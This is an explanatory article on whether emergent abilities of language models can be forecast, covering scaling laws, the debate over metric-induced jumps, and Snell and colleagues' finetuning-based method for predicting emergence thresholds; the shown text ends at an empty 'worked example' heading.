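# Predicting emergent capabilities by finetuning: can abilities that appear suddenly at scale be forecast?

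## What emergent abilities are and why they are hard to forecast

An emergent ability is a skill that stronger language models have and weaker ones lack, and that no one would expect from the weaker models' scores. Arithmetic is the usual example. In a series of models of growing size, several in a row may get nearly every three-digit sum wrong, and then the next gets many of them right. Since 2022 researchers have argued over how common such jumps are, whether some result from how tests are scored, and whether anyone could have predicted them. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, proposed a forecasting method that gives the weaker models extra training on the task and extrapolates from the result.

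People who want such forecasts have to act before the stronger model exists. A developer choosing between two training datasets to improve coding may see no difference in small trial models, because none of them can code yet. Snell and colleagues note that forecasts also matter to investors, and to policymakers who need time to prepare for dangerous abilities such as deception or writing malicious software. If today's model scores zero on a hazardous task, a safety team can be reassured about that model but can infer almost nothing about the next one. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), a paper on predicting when abilities appear during training, treats this unpredictability as a safety problem for the largest systems, because their developers would like warning of an ability before any model has it.

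### Training, loss and compute

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, given the tokens before it. Tokens are words or fragments of words. During pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token that follows. The pretraining loss is the model's average error at this task, so lower is better. The loss for a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A loss of 2.3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 10% for the correct token, and a loss of 2.0 nats to about 13.5%.

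Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in pretraining. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual estimate, C ≈ 6ND, for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens of text. Each parameter requires about two operations per token to compute the model's prediction and about four more to compute how the parameters should change. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

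There are two common ways to get a pretrained model to do a particular task. In few-shot prompting, the tester puts a few solved examples in the prompt before a new question, without changing the model's parameters. In finetuning, the developer changes the parameters by training the model further on examples of the task. Rogers and Luccioni (2024) point out in *Position* that we should expect the same model to do better after finetuning than with a few-shot prompt, though finetuning takes more data and training. Most claims about emergence concern few-shot scores.

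### Loss is predictable, task scores much less so

Pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. Kaplan and colleagues found that it follows a power law, meaning that each multiplication of scale by a fixed factor multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. When data is plentiful, their law for model size is

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude.

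The formula in general use today comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, since text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is for training on a finite amount of text. The constants depend on the text and on how developers split it into tokens. For C4, a public collection of web pages, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a fit that works out at E ≈ 1.87, A ≈ 521, B ≈ 1,488 and α = β ≈ 0.353. With 20 tokens per parameter, those constants give the following losses.

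| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) | Predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.56 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.18 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.01 |

Even extrapolating loss is less exact than its reputation suggests. The replication study *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the formula to data from Hoffmann and colleagues and got constants that, taken together, differed significantly from the published ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted models and the target widens. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that fits to separate samples of small models agree near the data but diverge farther from it, because small models constrain E very poorly.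 Still, loss curves don't stay flat for several orders of magnitude and then bend, as the curves for emergent abilities can.

Downstream accuracy, the share of a benchmark's questions that a model answers correctly, can be hard to predict from pretraining loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on how task scores change with pretraining loss. After a suitable transformation, the scores closely fit a linear trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the trend.

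### How the idea arose

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) popularized the term "emergent abilities". In it, Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do. They add that extrapolating the smaller models' performance therefore could not have predicted the ability. When performance is plotted against scale, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance.

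Their survey lists dozens of cases. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model family, scored close to zero on a test of mostly three-digit addition and subtraction until the version with 13 billion parameters, trained with about 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 did better than guessing only at its full size of 175 billion parameters, trained with 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs. The task that needed the most compute was Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Google's PaLM was the first model to succeed at it, after training with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

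Word in Context also shows that flat performance across model sizes can mislead. The largest GPT-3 model failed the task, and its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause. They proposed trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM kept the one-directional design, used roughly eight times GPT-3's compute, and succeeded at the task.

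Current models are far beyond all of these thresholds, which also varied between models. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOPs for the arithmetic test, about four times as much as GPT-3. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where larger models trained with more compute had not, possibly because of better data. The claim about prediction has lasted. Wei and colleagues argue that the jump cannot be forecast from the same scores on smaller models, which leaves open whether some other measurement of those models could forecast it.

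Four benchmarks recur in the research on that question, because openly available models rise from chance to better than chance on them.

| Benchmark | Task | Answer format | Score without the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects, from history to law | Choice of four | 25% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics word problems | A number the model must produce itself; only an exact match counts | Near 0%; 2.6% for always giving the commonest answer |
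| CommonsenseQA | Everyday common-sense questions | Choice of five | 20% |
| CoLA | Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English | Yes or no | 0 on the Matthews correlation, where 1 is perfect |

CoLA uses a correlation rather than accuracy because most of its sentences are acceptable, so a model that always answered "yes" would have fairly high accuracy.

### Forecasting before the rise and after it

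Snell and colleagues separate two forecasting problems. In the post-emergence case, some existing models already score above chance and improve with scale, so forecasters can extend the trend. Snell and colleagues consider this largely workable, citing an OpenAI forecast across a thousandfold gap in compute. They may be a little too optimistic. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes fitting an S-shaped curve to a model's HellaSwag accuracy partway through training. HellaSwag is a common-sense test on which scores climb early, but the curve overshot the later scores by about 11 percentage points. The same procedure missed by only 2 points on another test.

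In the pre-emergence case, every available model performs at or near chance. The forecaster has to predict where performance will begin to rise (the point of emergence) without having seen any of the increase.

A small calculation shows how little the scores help. Take a test of 1,000 questions with free-form answers, and suppose that the largest model so far used 10²² FLOPs. Let accuracy follow a logistic curve, the commonest S-shape:

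accuracy = 90% / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of compute, m is the midpoint of the rise and k is its steepness. Curve A has m = 23.5 and k = 4. Curve B has m = 25.5 and k = 2, so it rises more gently and reaches its midpoint at 100 times as much compute.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 10²¹ | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 10²² (largest model so far) | 0.2% | 0.1% |
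| 10²³ | 10.7% | 0.6% |
| 10²⁴ | 79.3% | 4.3% |
| 10²⁵ | 89.8% | 24.2% |

Suppose the largest model gets exactly one question right. The probability of that result is about 24% under curve A and about 36% under curve B, too small a difference to choose between them. But with a hundred times more compute, the model would pass the test under curve A and still fail nearly all of it under curve B. A flat line at 0.1%, on which the ability never appears, fits the result just as well. Multiple-choice tests make forecasting harder still, because with four options per question and 1,000 questions, chance alone moves the score by about 1.4 points either way, enough to hide the start of a real rise.

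More precise testing would help less than one might hope. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, studied S-curves in general, including those for epidemics and oil production. Early data reveal a lot about the initial growth rate but very little about the midpoint or the ceiling, which depend on whatever slows the growth later. They construct families of curves that are identical until halfway to their ceilings, so even unlimited noise-free early data could not tell them apart. A forecaster can get a single answer by assuming one simple formula, but the certainty then comes from the formula. Before an ability emerges, forecasters also lack the visible growth they would need to estimate the growth rate.

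### Why researchers plot scores against loss

Early plots of emergent abilities are confusing partly because their horizontal axis shows model size or compute, and neither determines how good a model is. Developers can use the same compute to train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, over seven points higher than Gopher.

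Pretraining loss accounts for such differences. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on one body of text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted accuracy against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve for each benchmark. Accuracy improved from the start on HellaSwag, but on MMLU and GSM8K it stayed at chance until the loss had dropped to about 2.2 nats, and then climbed. If models with equal loss have equal ability, a forecaster can use checkpoints (copies of one model saved during training) instead of training a separate model for every point on the graph.

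The figure of 2.2 does not carry over to other models. Snell and colleagues studied OpenLLaMA, a family trained on different text, and found that the rise began at about 1.81 nats for MMLU and 1.98 for GSM8K. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that the choice of pretraining data has the largest effect on how a model's training loss translates into its loss on test tasks, and Lourie and colleagues treat loss as a stand-in for ability only while the data stays fixed. Developers generally change the training data between generations, so loss no longer gives them a common scale for comparing those models' abilities.

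Measuring emergence by loss also makes forecasting errors look small. In the C4 formula above, at 20 tokens per parameter, lowering loss from 2.18 to 2.08 nats takes about nine times as much compute. A forecast that misses the point of emergence by 0.1 nats can therefore be wrong by nearly a factor of ten in training compute. Plotting scores against loss instead of compute also gives forecasters no new trend to extrapolate, because the MMLU and GSM8K scores that Du and colleagues plotted are as flat above 2.2 nats as they would be against compute.

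## Measurement studies: is the jump real or made by the metric?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps in plots of emergent abilities come from the choice of scoring rule. On their account, models improve steadily, but an all-or-nothing score makes the improvement look sudden. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and both Du and colleagues and Snell and colleagues reply to it directly. If the argument holds, forecasters might be able to see steady improvement in the stretch that looks flat before an ability emerges, just by scoring weak models differently.

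### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues begin with a single token. They suppose that a model's loss per token falls as a power law in its number of parameters N, where c and α are constants and α is negative:

loss(N) = (N / c)^α

The probability of getting a token right is then p = e^(−loss). Suppose a task requires L tokens, all of them correct, and errors on different tokens are independent. The model succeeds with probability

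exact match ≈ p^L = e^(−L × loss)

If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets a 10-token answer entirely right about 0.1% of the time at p = 0.5, 35% at p = 0.9, and 90% at p = 0.99. The model at p = 0.5 almost never gets the whole answer right, but it has already learned a lot, since it chooses among tens of thousands of possible tokens at each step.

We can instead count mistakes using token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Its expected value is roughly L × (1 − p), so the same three models make about 5, 1 and 0.1 mistakes per answer.

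The contrast is clearer across a family of models. In this hypothetical example, each tenfold increase in model size cuts the loss per answer token by 60%.

| Relative size | Loss per token (nats) | p | Wrong tokens out of 10 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 8.6 | 0.0% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 2.7 | 4.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 1.2 | 27.8% |
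| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |

The loss falls at the same rate throughout, but exact match appears to take off somewhere around size 100.

Small tests make the effect worse. The model of relative size 10 answers about one question in 3,000 correctly, so it would score zero on a 1,000-question test about 70% of the time, and a reader of the plot would conclude that it cannot do the task. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution. They add that researchers often have only a few large models to test, which leaves gaps in the curve where it rises.

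Accuracy on a multiple-choice question is a step function of the model's probabilities. The model scores 1 if it gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.45 to 0.55 raises the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, a continuous metric, changes much less. It sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. In its simplest two-option form it is (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct option, and in this example it falls from 0.30 to 0.20.

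But a benchmark score averages over many questions. If the questions crossed the threshold at different model sizes, average accuracy would rise gradually even though each question switched abruptly from wrong to right. The step on individual questions can explain a jump in the whole benchmark only if many of them cross at about the same size.

The derivation also assumes that errors are independent and that the error rate is the same for every token. Schaeffer and colleagues know that both assumptions are false, and they acknowledge in their appendix that one step is a very rough approximation. If a model gets half of its answers entirely right and the other half entirely wrong, p averages 0.5, but exact match is 50%, not the 0.1% that independent errors would give.

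A more important assumption is that the loss on the task's own tokens falls smoothly. Most of the evidence for smooth scaling concerns the average loss over all the text. Du and colleagues point out that a model may already have fitted one pattern, such as addition, while it still fits the rest of its training text poorly. A narrow skill could therefore appear suddenly and barely change the average. So the mathematics shows that a metric can create a jump, but only experiments can show whether it did in a particular case.

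### Three tests of the argument

In the first experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models from the GPT-3 family, including versions trained to follow instructions, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily from model to model.

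Generating more test questions showed that every model in the family did better than chance, even under exact match. As the answers got longer, accuracy fell roughly geometrically, as p^L implies, and the number of wrong tokens grew roughly linearly.

The result about length is probably the most convincing, because the formula predicts it from the scores on short answers, with little room for later adjustment. The claim of smoothness is weaker, since four models are not many for judging the shape of a curve. A model can also reduce its edit distance by getting the length and first digit of the answer right, which takes a rough sense of magnitude but no carrying. Such partial credit may be of little use for predicting when the model will be able to add.

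Schaeffer and colleagues ran their second test on BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Its developers had already noticed that accuracy on a task could jump while the loss on the answers did not. Most of the models were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues worked from published results. They used the emergence score, which divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. The sign is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. Results of 1, 2, 1, 2 and 50 give an emergence score of 49, whereas a steady climb of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 gives 4.

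Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most 5 showed signs of emergence. Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 survey, had compiled a list of emergent abilities by hand, and more than 92% of its BIG-Bench cases similarly appeared under just two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match.

That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often each metric is used. If most tasks report one of those two, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. Rescoring the same outputs is a better test, which Schaeffer and colleagues could run on the LaMDA models because their outputs were public. When they took tasks on which LaMDA's performance jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored the outputs with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

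Du and colleagues dispute this result, noting that a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. Suppose there are four options, each correct equally often. A model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that always gives 25% to each option scores 0.75. The second score is much better, though neither model has used the question. Only scores below 0.75 are better than an uninformed guess.

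They then worked out the equivalent baselines for the four LaMDA tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues had plotted, assuming that the plots divided the score by the number of options. The baselines were 0.25 for the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 for the one with four and 0.16 for the one with five. Only the largest LaMDA model beat them. If that guess about the scaling is right, the smaller models were becoming less overconfident but still could not do the tasks. The general objection to the Brier score holds either way.

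The third test created jumps where nobody had reported any. Schaeffer and colleagues trained autoencoders, small networks that compress and then reconstruct images. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when they instead counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, a sharp "ability" to reconstruct images appeared. They got similar jumps from networks that classify handwritten characters and digits by counting a group of up to five images as a success only if every image was classified correctly. These experiments show that the choice of metric is enough to produce a sudden jump, but they cannot show that it caused the jumps reported in language models.

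Schaeffer and colleagues also worry that some jumps arise by chance, because BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations of task, metric and model family at around a million. Their own figures multiply to about 88,000, which is still enough for this to happen.

Despite its reputation, the paper concludes only that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages. Its limitations section states that it does not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less guarded in an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, where he said the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

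### Benchmarks that stay flat under continuous metrics

If all-or-nothing scoring fully explained the jump, a continuous metric should remove the flat stretch before it. Du and colleagues tested this on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, using models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They measured accuracy, the probability given to the correct answer, and the Brier score at checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart.

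All three scores began to show real improvement at about the same pretraining loss, near 2.2 nats. The Brier score fell before that point, but it was no better than the 0.75 of a uniform guess.

A comparison between benchmarks in the same study is, if anything, stronger evidence, because some benchmarks show a flat stretch and others don't under the same scoring rules. RACE, a reading test made of multiple-choice exam questions, has a prompt much like MMLU's and is also scored by accuracy, but performance on it improved from the start of training. TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, counts only exact matches, yet its scores tracked the loss almost linearly, with a correlation of −0.994. Du and colleagues suggest that difficulty explains the difference, because RACE supplies an article that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge from school, university and professional exams.

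Snell and colleagues report a similar finding in an appendix. They plotted performance on MMLU with five solved examples in the prompt and CommonsenseQA with six, first by accuracy and then by a continuous metric based on log-probability. Both benchmarks showed emergence under both metrics. They also cite a similar result from earlier research on DeepMind's Chinchilla by Lieberum and colleagues.

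One reason for caution is that Du and colleagues applied continuous metrics to MMLU and C-Eval but not to GSM8K, where the p^L argument should apply best because the problems take a chain of correct steps. Another is that MMLU usually requires the model to reply with a letter. The model might know a good deal about a subject before it can connect that knowledge to the right letter, so even a continuous metric based on the letter's probability can miss this earlier progress.

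What these studies found is also less dramatic than the word "jump" suggests. In Du and colleagues' plots, the climb after the threshold is gradual. They define an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it, and they write normalized performance as

performance = f(loss) if loss < η, and 0 otherwise

where η is the threshold and f rises as the loss falls. Nothing in this formula requires a leap at η. A curve that bends from flat to gently sloping satisfies it.

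### Abrupt scores and abrupt models

Much of this debate conflates three questions: whether the model changes abruptly, whether its score does, and whether anyone can forecast either change. The answers can differ. For example, water freezes abruptly but at a known temperature, and hardly anyone can predict share prices even though they mostly move in small steps.

The evidence is fairly clear that a score can change abruptly while the model improves steadily, as with GPT-3's arithmetic. The statement "this ability is emergent" is therefore incomplete. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) defines emergence as a property of a model family, task, metric and prompt taken together. The paper also states that its method can only classify emergence at the model sizes it examined. A jump between two sizes may appear only because nobody trained a model of a size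 in between.

It is less clear whether the models themselves change abruptly. For arithmetic, the larger test is evidence against an abrupt change, since even the weakest GPT-3 model had some success on it. For MMLU, two research groups found that the flat stretch remains under a different metric, so something besides the scoring rule must be involved. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) contrasts the explanation that the metric causes the sharpness with the explanation that a threshold in learning does. Both explanations can be right if they apply to different tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves allow that some abilities may appear abruptly while others only seem to.

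Task scores alone, even continuous ones, cannot show why performance stays flat and then rises. A model might acquire several components of a skill gradually and succeed only once it has them all, or it might learn the decisive component suddenly. Both would produce the same pattern. To tell them apart, researchers need to examine the components and repeat the training runs to check that the rise is not an accident of one random seed.

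### Smooth afterwards, predictable beforehand?

For forecasting, the most serious objection to the mirage argument is that it relies on hindsight. Anyone who has seen a whole rising curve can find a scale on which it looks straight. In the invented model family above, exact match becomes a straight line when log(−ln(exact match)) is plotted against log(model size). But a forecaster in 2020 with two small models, both scoring zero on a test of ordinary size, could not have plotted those points, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

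Wei and colleagues' definition concerns only extrapolation from the smaller models' own scores, so finding a better metric later does not contradict it. But it does show that someone who had known which metric to use might have been able to forecast the jump.

Finding that metric may be hard, as Snell and colleagues note, citing Barak's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). Barak opens with a case from 2018, when OpenAI's first GPT model became able to judge the sentiment of a sentence partway through training. The test was whether the model gave "very positive" or "very negative" the higher probability as a continuation, and performance jumped. The underlying probabilities were continuous, but someone would have had to choose to track those two phrases.

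The objection that smooth metrics were chosen in hindsight can be overstated. The Brier score was proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, edit distance is also long-standing, and neither was designed to make emergence disappear. Teachers also routinely give partial credit for nearly correct answers. The fair test is to fix such a metric in advance and see whether performance improves smoothly on benchmarks that weren't used to choose it. In something close to this test, performance improved smoothly on arithmetic but not on MMLU, where Du and colleagues used the Brier score.

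Recent work offers some evidence that better continuous metrics can help with forecasting. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* computes its measures token by token on expert-written solutions, and fixes those measures before looking at the later results. Over an 18-fold range of training compute, accuracy forecasts based on these measures had about half the error of those based on loss or compute.

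A second problem remains even when a metric is smooth and predictable, because people sometimes care about the all-or-nothing outcome. Snell and colleagues say this is true in many practical and policy settings. For example, malicious software either runs or doesn't, and learning that it nearly worked would not reassure a safety team much. The forecaster then has to convert the smooth metric back into a success rate, which magnifies errors.

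If an answer is 50 tokens long and errors are independent, a forecaster who expects a loss of 0.10 nats per token will predict a success rate of 0.7%. If the true loss turns out to be 0.05 nats, the actual success rate is 8.2%, so an error of only 0.05 nats per token makes the prediction too low by a factor of about 12.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting, and that measuring low success rates with an all-or-nothing metric requires a great deal of test data or many sampled answers to each question. Both points seem right whether or not the jump is real.

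### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast

A follow-up paper makes the 2023 argument look less reassuring for forecasters. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied where predictability is lost in going from a model's loss to its accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark. They found that the incorrect answer choices account for much of the difficulty.

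Evaluators calculate multiple-choice accuracy in several steps. They first convert the model's log-probability for the correct option to an ordinary probability. This probability is relative to all possible continuations, most of which are not listed options. They then keep only the listed options and rescale their probabilities to add up to 100%. Finally, they mark the answer correct if the right option has the highest probability.

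An invented question with four options shows what can happen along the way.

| Model | Right option | Wrong option 1 | Wrong option 2 | Wrong option 3 | Share of the right option | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 25% | 0 |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25% | 0 |
| Large | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 50% | 1 |

The probability of the right option rises fivefold from the small model to the medium one. Its share of the total probability given to the options stays at 25%, because the combined probability of the wrong options also rises fivefold. That could happen if the medium model had learned what sort of thing counts as an answer but not which one is correct.

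Xia and colleagues had found that the probability of correct BIG-Bench answers rises smoothly on almost all tasks. Du and colleagues made the same complaint about that work, noting that the probability of incorrect answers rose too and that the two separated only towards the end of training.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and RACE. Many of the data points came from intermediate checkpoints. For each question, the researchers calculated how closely the models' scores followed training compute.

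On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right option had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Converting it to a probability didn't change the correlations, because the models stayed in the same order. When the probability was computed over only the listed options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40%. Switching to accuracy lowered the correlations further. The metrics kept this order, from most to least correlated with compute, in at least 82% of the tested combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic.

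The reason is that the probability a model gives the right option often doesn't determine whether its answer is scored as correct. Suppose that probability is 40% on a four-option question. The model is correct if the remaining 60% is split evenly, with 20% on each wrong option, but wrong if one of them gets 50%. The right option is certain to win only if its probability is above 50%, and certain to lose only if it is below 25%. For models near the point of emergence, many questions fall between these two thresholds.

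Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over thousands of questions, because accuracy is not a simple average of probabilities. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score on that question changes only if one of them was competing with the right answer, and gains on some questions don't necessarily offset losses on others.

The Brier score, which had removed the jumps in the 2023 paper, did not help in the 2024 paper. It also depends on the wrong options, and its correlations with compute were about the same as those of the right option's share. The two papers do not strictly contradict each other, since a curve can look smooth on average while individual questions remain hard to predict. But the 2024 results are a reason to be less confident that a continuous metric, like those used in the 2023 paper, makes emergent abilities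 predictable.

The correlations describe how scores changed with compute among existing models, so even a strong one is weaker evidence than a successful forecast of a larger model. Some of the low correlations may also come from questions that none of these fairly small models could answer, which left no progress to detect.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option as well as the right one, separately for every question. These probabilities tend to rise together as compute increases, so there is a trend to extrapolate. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude, and they leave open whether anyone can extrapolate such noisy trends.

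## The finetuning experiment: how Snell and colleagues forecast the threshold

Snell and colleagues look for progress that a weak model's accuracy doesn't show by finetuning the model on the task, keeping the usual score rather than rescoring its answers. They find how low a model's pretraining loss must be before finetuning lifts it above chance, then repeat this with fewer and fewer finetuning examples. Finally, they extrapolate the results down to a handful of examples to forecast the threshold for an ordinary few-shot prompt.

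Snell and colleagues call forecasting from pre-emergence models "emergence prediction". They forecast only the pretraining loss at which few-shot performance will start to rise, not how fast or how high it will climb. They want a probability distribution over possible thresholds as well as a best estimate, since noisy data may not support a precise answer.

### Finetuning moves the threshold

The experiments required a family of models with saved checkpoints, so Snell and colleagues used OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA*, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA models. Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu at Berkeley trained the models from scratch on public text. The first version includes models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters (3B, 7B and 13B), each trained on 1 trillion tokens. With few-shot prompts, the 3B model stays at or near chance on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA throughout training, while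 the 7B and 13B models rise above chance on all four before training ends.

Snell and colleagues finetuned checkpoints of every size and plotted the scores against pretraining loss. On MMLU and GSM8K, the finetuned models' scores stayed flat and then rose, as the prompted models' scores did, but the rise began at a higher loss, that is, in weaker models. After finetuning, models of different sizes but equal loss scored about the same, as Du and colleagues had found for prompted models.

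Snell and colleagues also finetuned the 3B checkpoints on random subsets of the data, and larger subsets moved the threshold further towards weaker models. On CoLA, the full training set moved it so far that every checkpoint they tested was past it.

As the forecaster removes finetuning examples, the threshold moves back towards stronger models, until it passes the best model available and the forecaster can no longer observe it. The method assumes that the threshold moves regularly enough to extrapolate from there to the few-shot case.

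That assumption is not derived. A few-shot prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so it is not the same as finetuning on six examples, and results from the two need not lie on one curve. Snell and colleagues defend the assumption by how close their forecasts come to the actual thresholds. They say they don't understand why finetuning moves the threshold, though some further trials suggest that it doesn't move much unless the parameters change.

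### Collecting the data

The forecast requires models of varying strength and finetuning sets of varying size. For each benchmark, Snell and colleagues used six to nine checkpoints from a single 3B training run. The earliest had seen 10 billion tokens and the last the full trillion. They started with the same six checkpoints for every task, then added earlier ones where the weakest of the six was already well past the threshold after finetuning on all the data.

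Each finetuning example consists of a question and its answer, and for GSM8K it also includes the working. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces a typical problem, in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The solution calculates May's sales (48/2 = 24), adds them to April's (48 + 24 = 72), and then states the answer. Snell and colleagues trained the models to write out such steps before the final number, and the few-shot prompts for GSM8K also contained worked solutions.

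GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems. *Improving Commonsense Question Answering by Graph-based Iterative Retrieval over Multiple Knowledge Sources* (2020) gives 9,741 training questions for CommonsenseQA, and *QFrCoLA* (2025) gives 8,551 training sentences for the English CoLA. MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues finetuned the models on its test questions and scored them on the separate validation set of 1,540. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) gives 14,079 test questions.

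They first tried half the data, a quarter, an eighth and so on, then added sizes close to the smallest at which the 3B checkpoints still showed a rise. They drew two random subsets for each fraction because a small sample may, by chance, be unusually helpful or unhelpful. The subset sizes and run counts below are calculated from the fractions and checkpoints they list.

| Benchmark | Finetuning examples available | Smallest subset | 3B checkpoints | Finetuning runs | Examples in the few-shot prompt |
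|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | about 7,500 | about 234 | 8 | 104 | 6 |
| MMLU | 14,079 | about 880 | 6 | 78 | 5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 9,741 | about 304 | 9 | 153 | 7 |
| CoLA | 8,551 | about 67 | 9 | 189 | 5 |

The finetuning runs needed little compute compared with pretraining because finetuning sets are far smaller. If a GSM8K problem and its solution take 200 tokens, and all 104 runs make ten passes over the full training set, together they would process about 1.6 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the number used to pretrain the 3B model. Most of the actual runs used smaller subsets, though trying several learning rates and batch sizes added to the compute.

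### The hinge and the emergence law

To forecast a threshold, one has to define it precisely. Snell and colleagues model performance as a hinge, a flat line joined to a sloping one:

Perf = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss and E is the point of emergence. If L is above E, the bracket is zero and the model scores B, the floor. Once L drops below E, the score rises in a straight line with slope A. This shape is called a ReLU. It is the straight-line case of Du and colleagues' definition, with E in place of their η.

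Real scores do not climb in a perfectly straight line, and earlier work had found that an exponential curve describes them well. Snell and colleagues prefer the hinge because it has a corner, whose position is what they want to predict.

The emergence law then describes how the corner moves with the number of finetuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The forecaster estimates k, α and C from the data. Since log 1 = 0, C is the threshold with a single example. A positive k means that more data raises the threshold loss, so weaker models can pass it. If α = 1, every doubling of the data moves the threshold by the same amount, but if α is above 1, later doublings move it further. Changing the base of the logarithm only rescales k, so it doesn't affect the forecast.

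Snell and colleagues chose this form because it fitted their results, and a power law in D itself generally gave worse forecasts. The logarithm is undefined at D = 0, so they stopped at D₀, the number of solved examples in the few-shot prompt.

### A worked example

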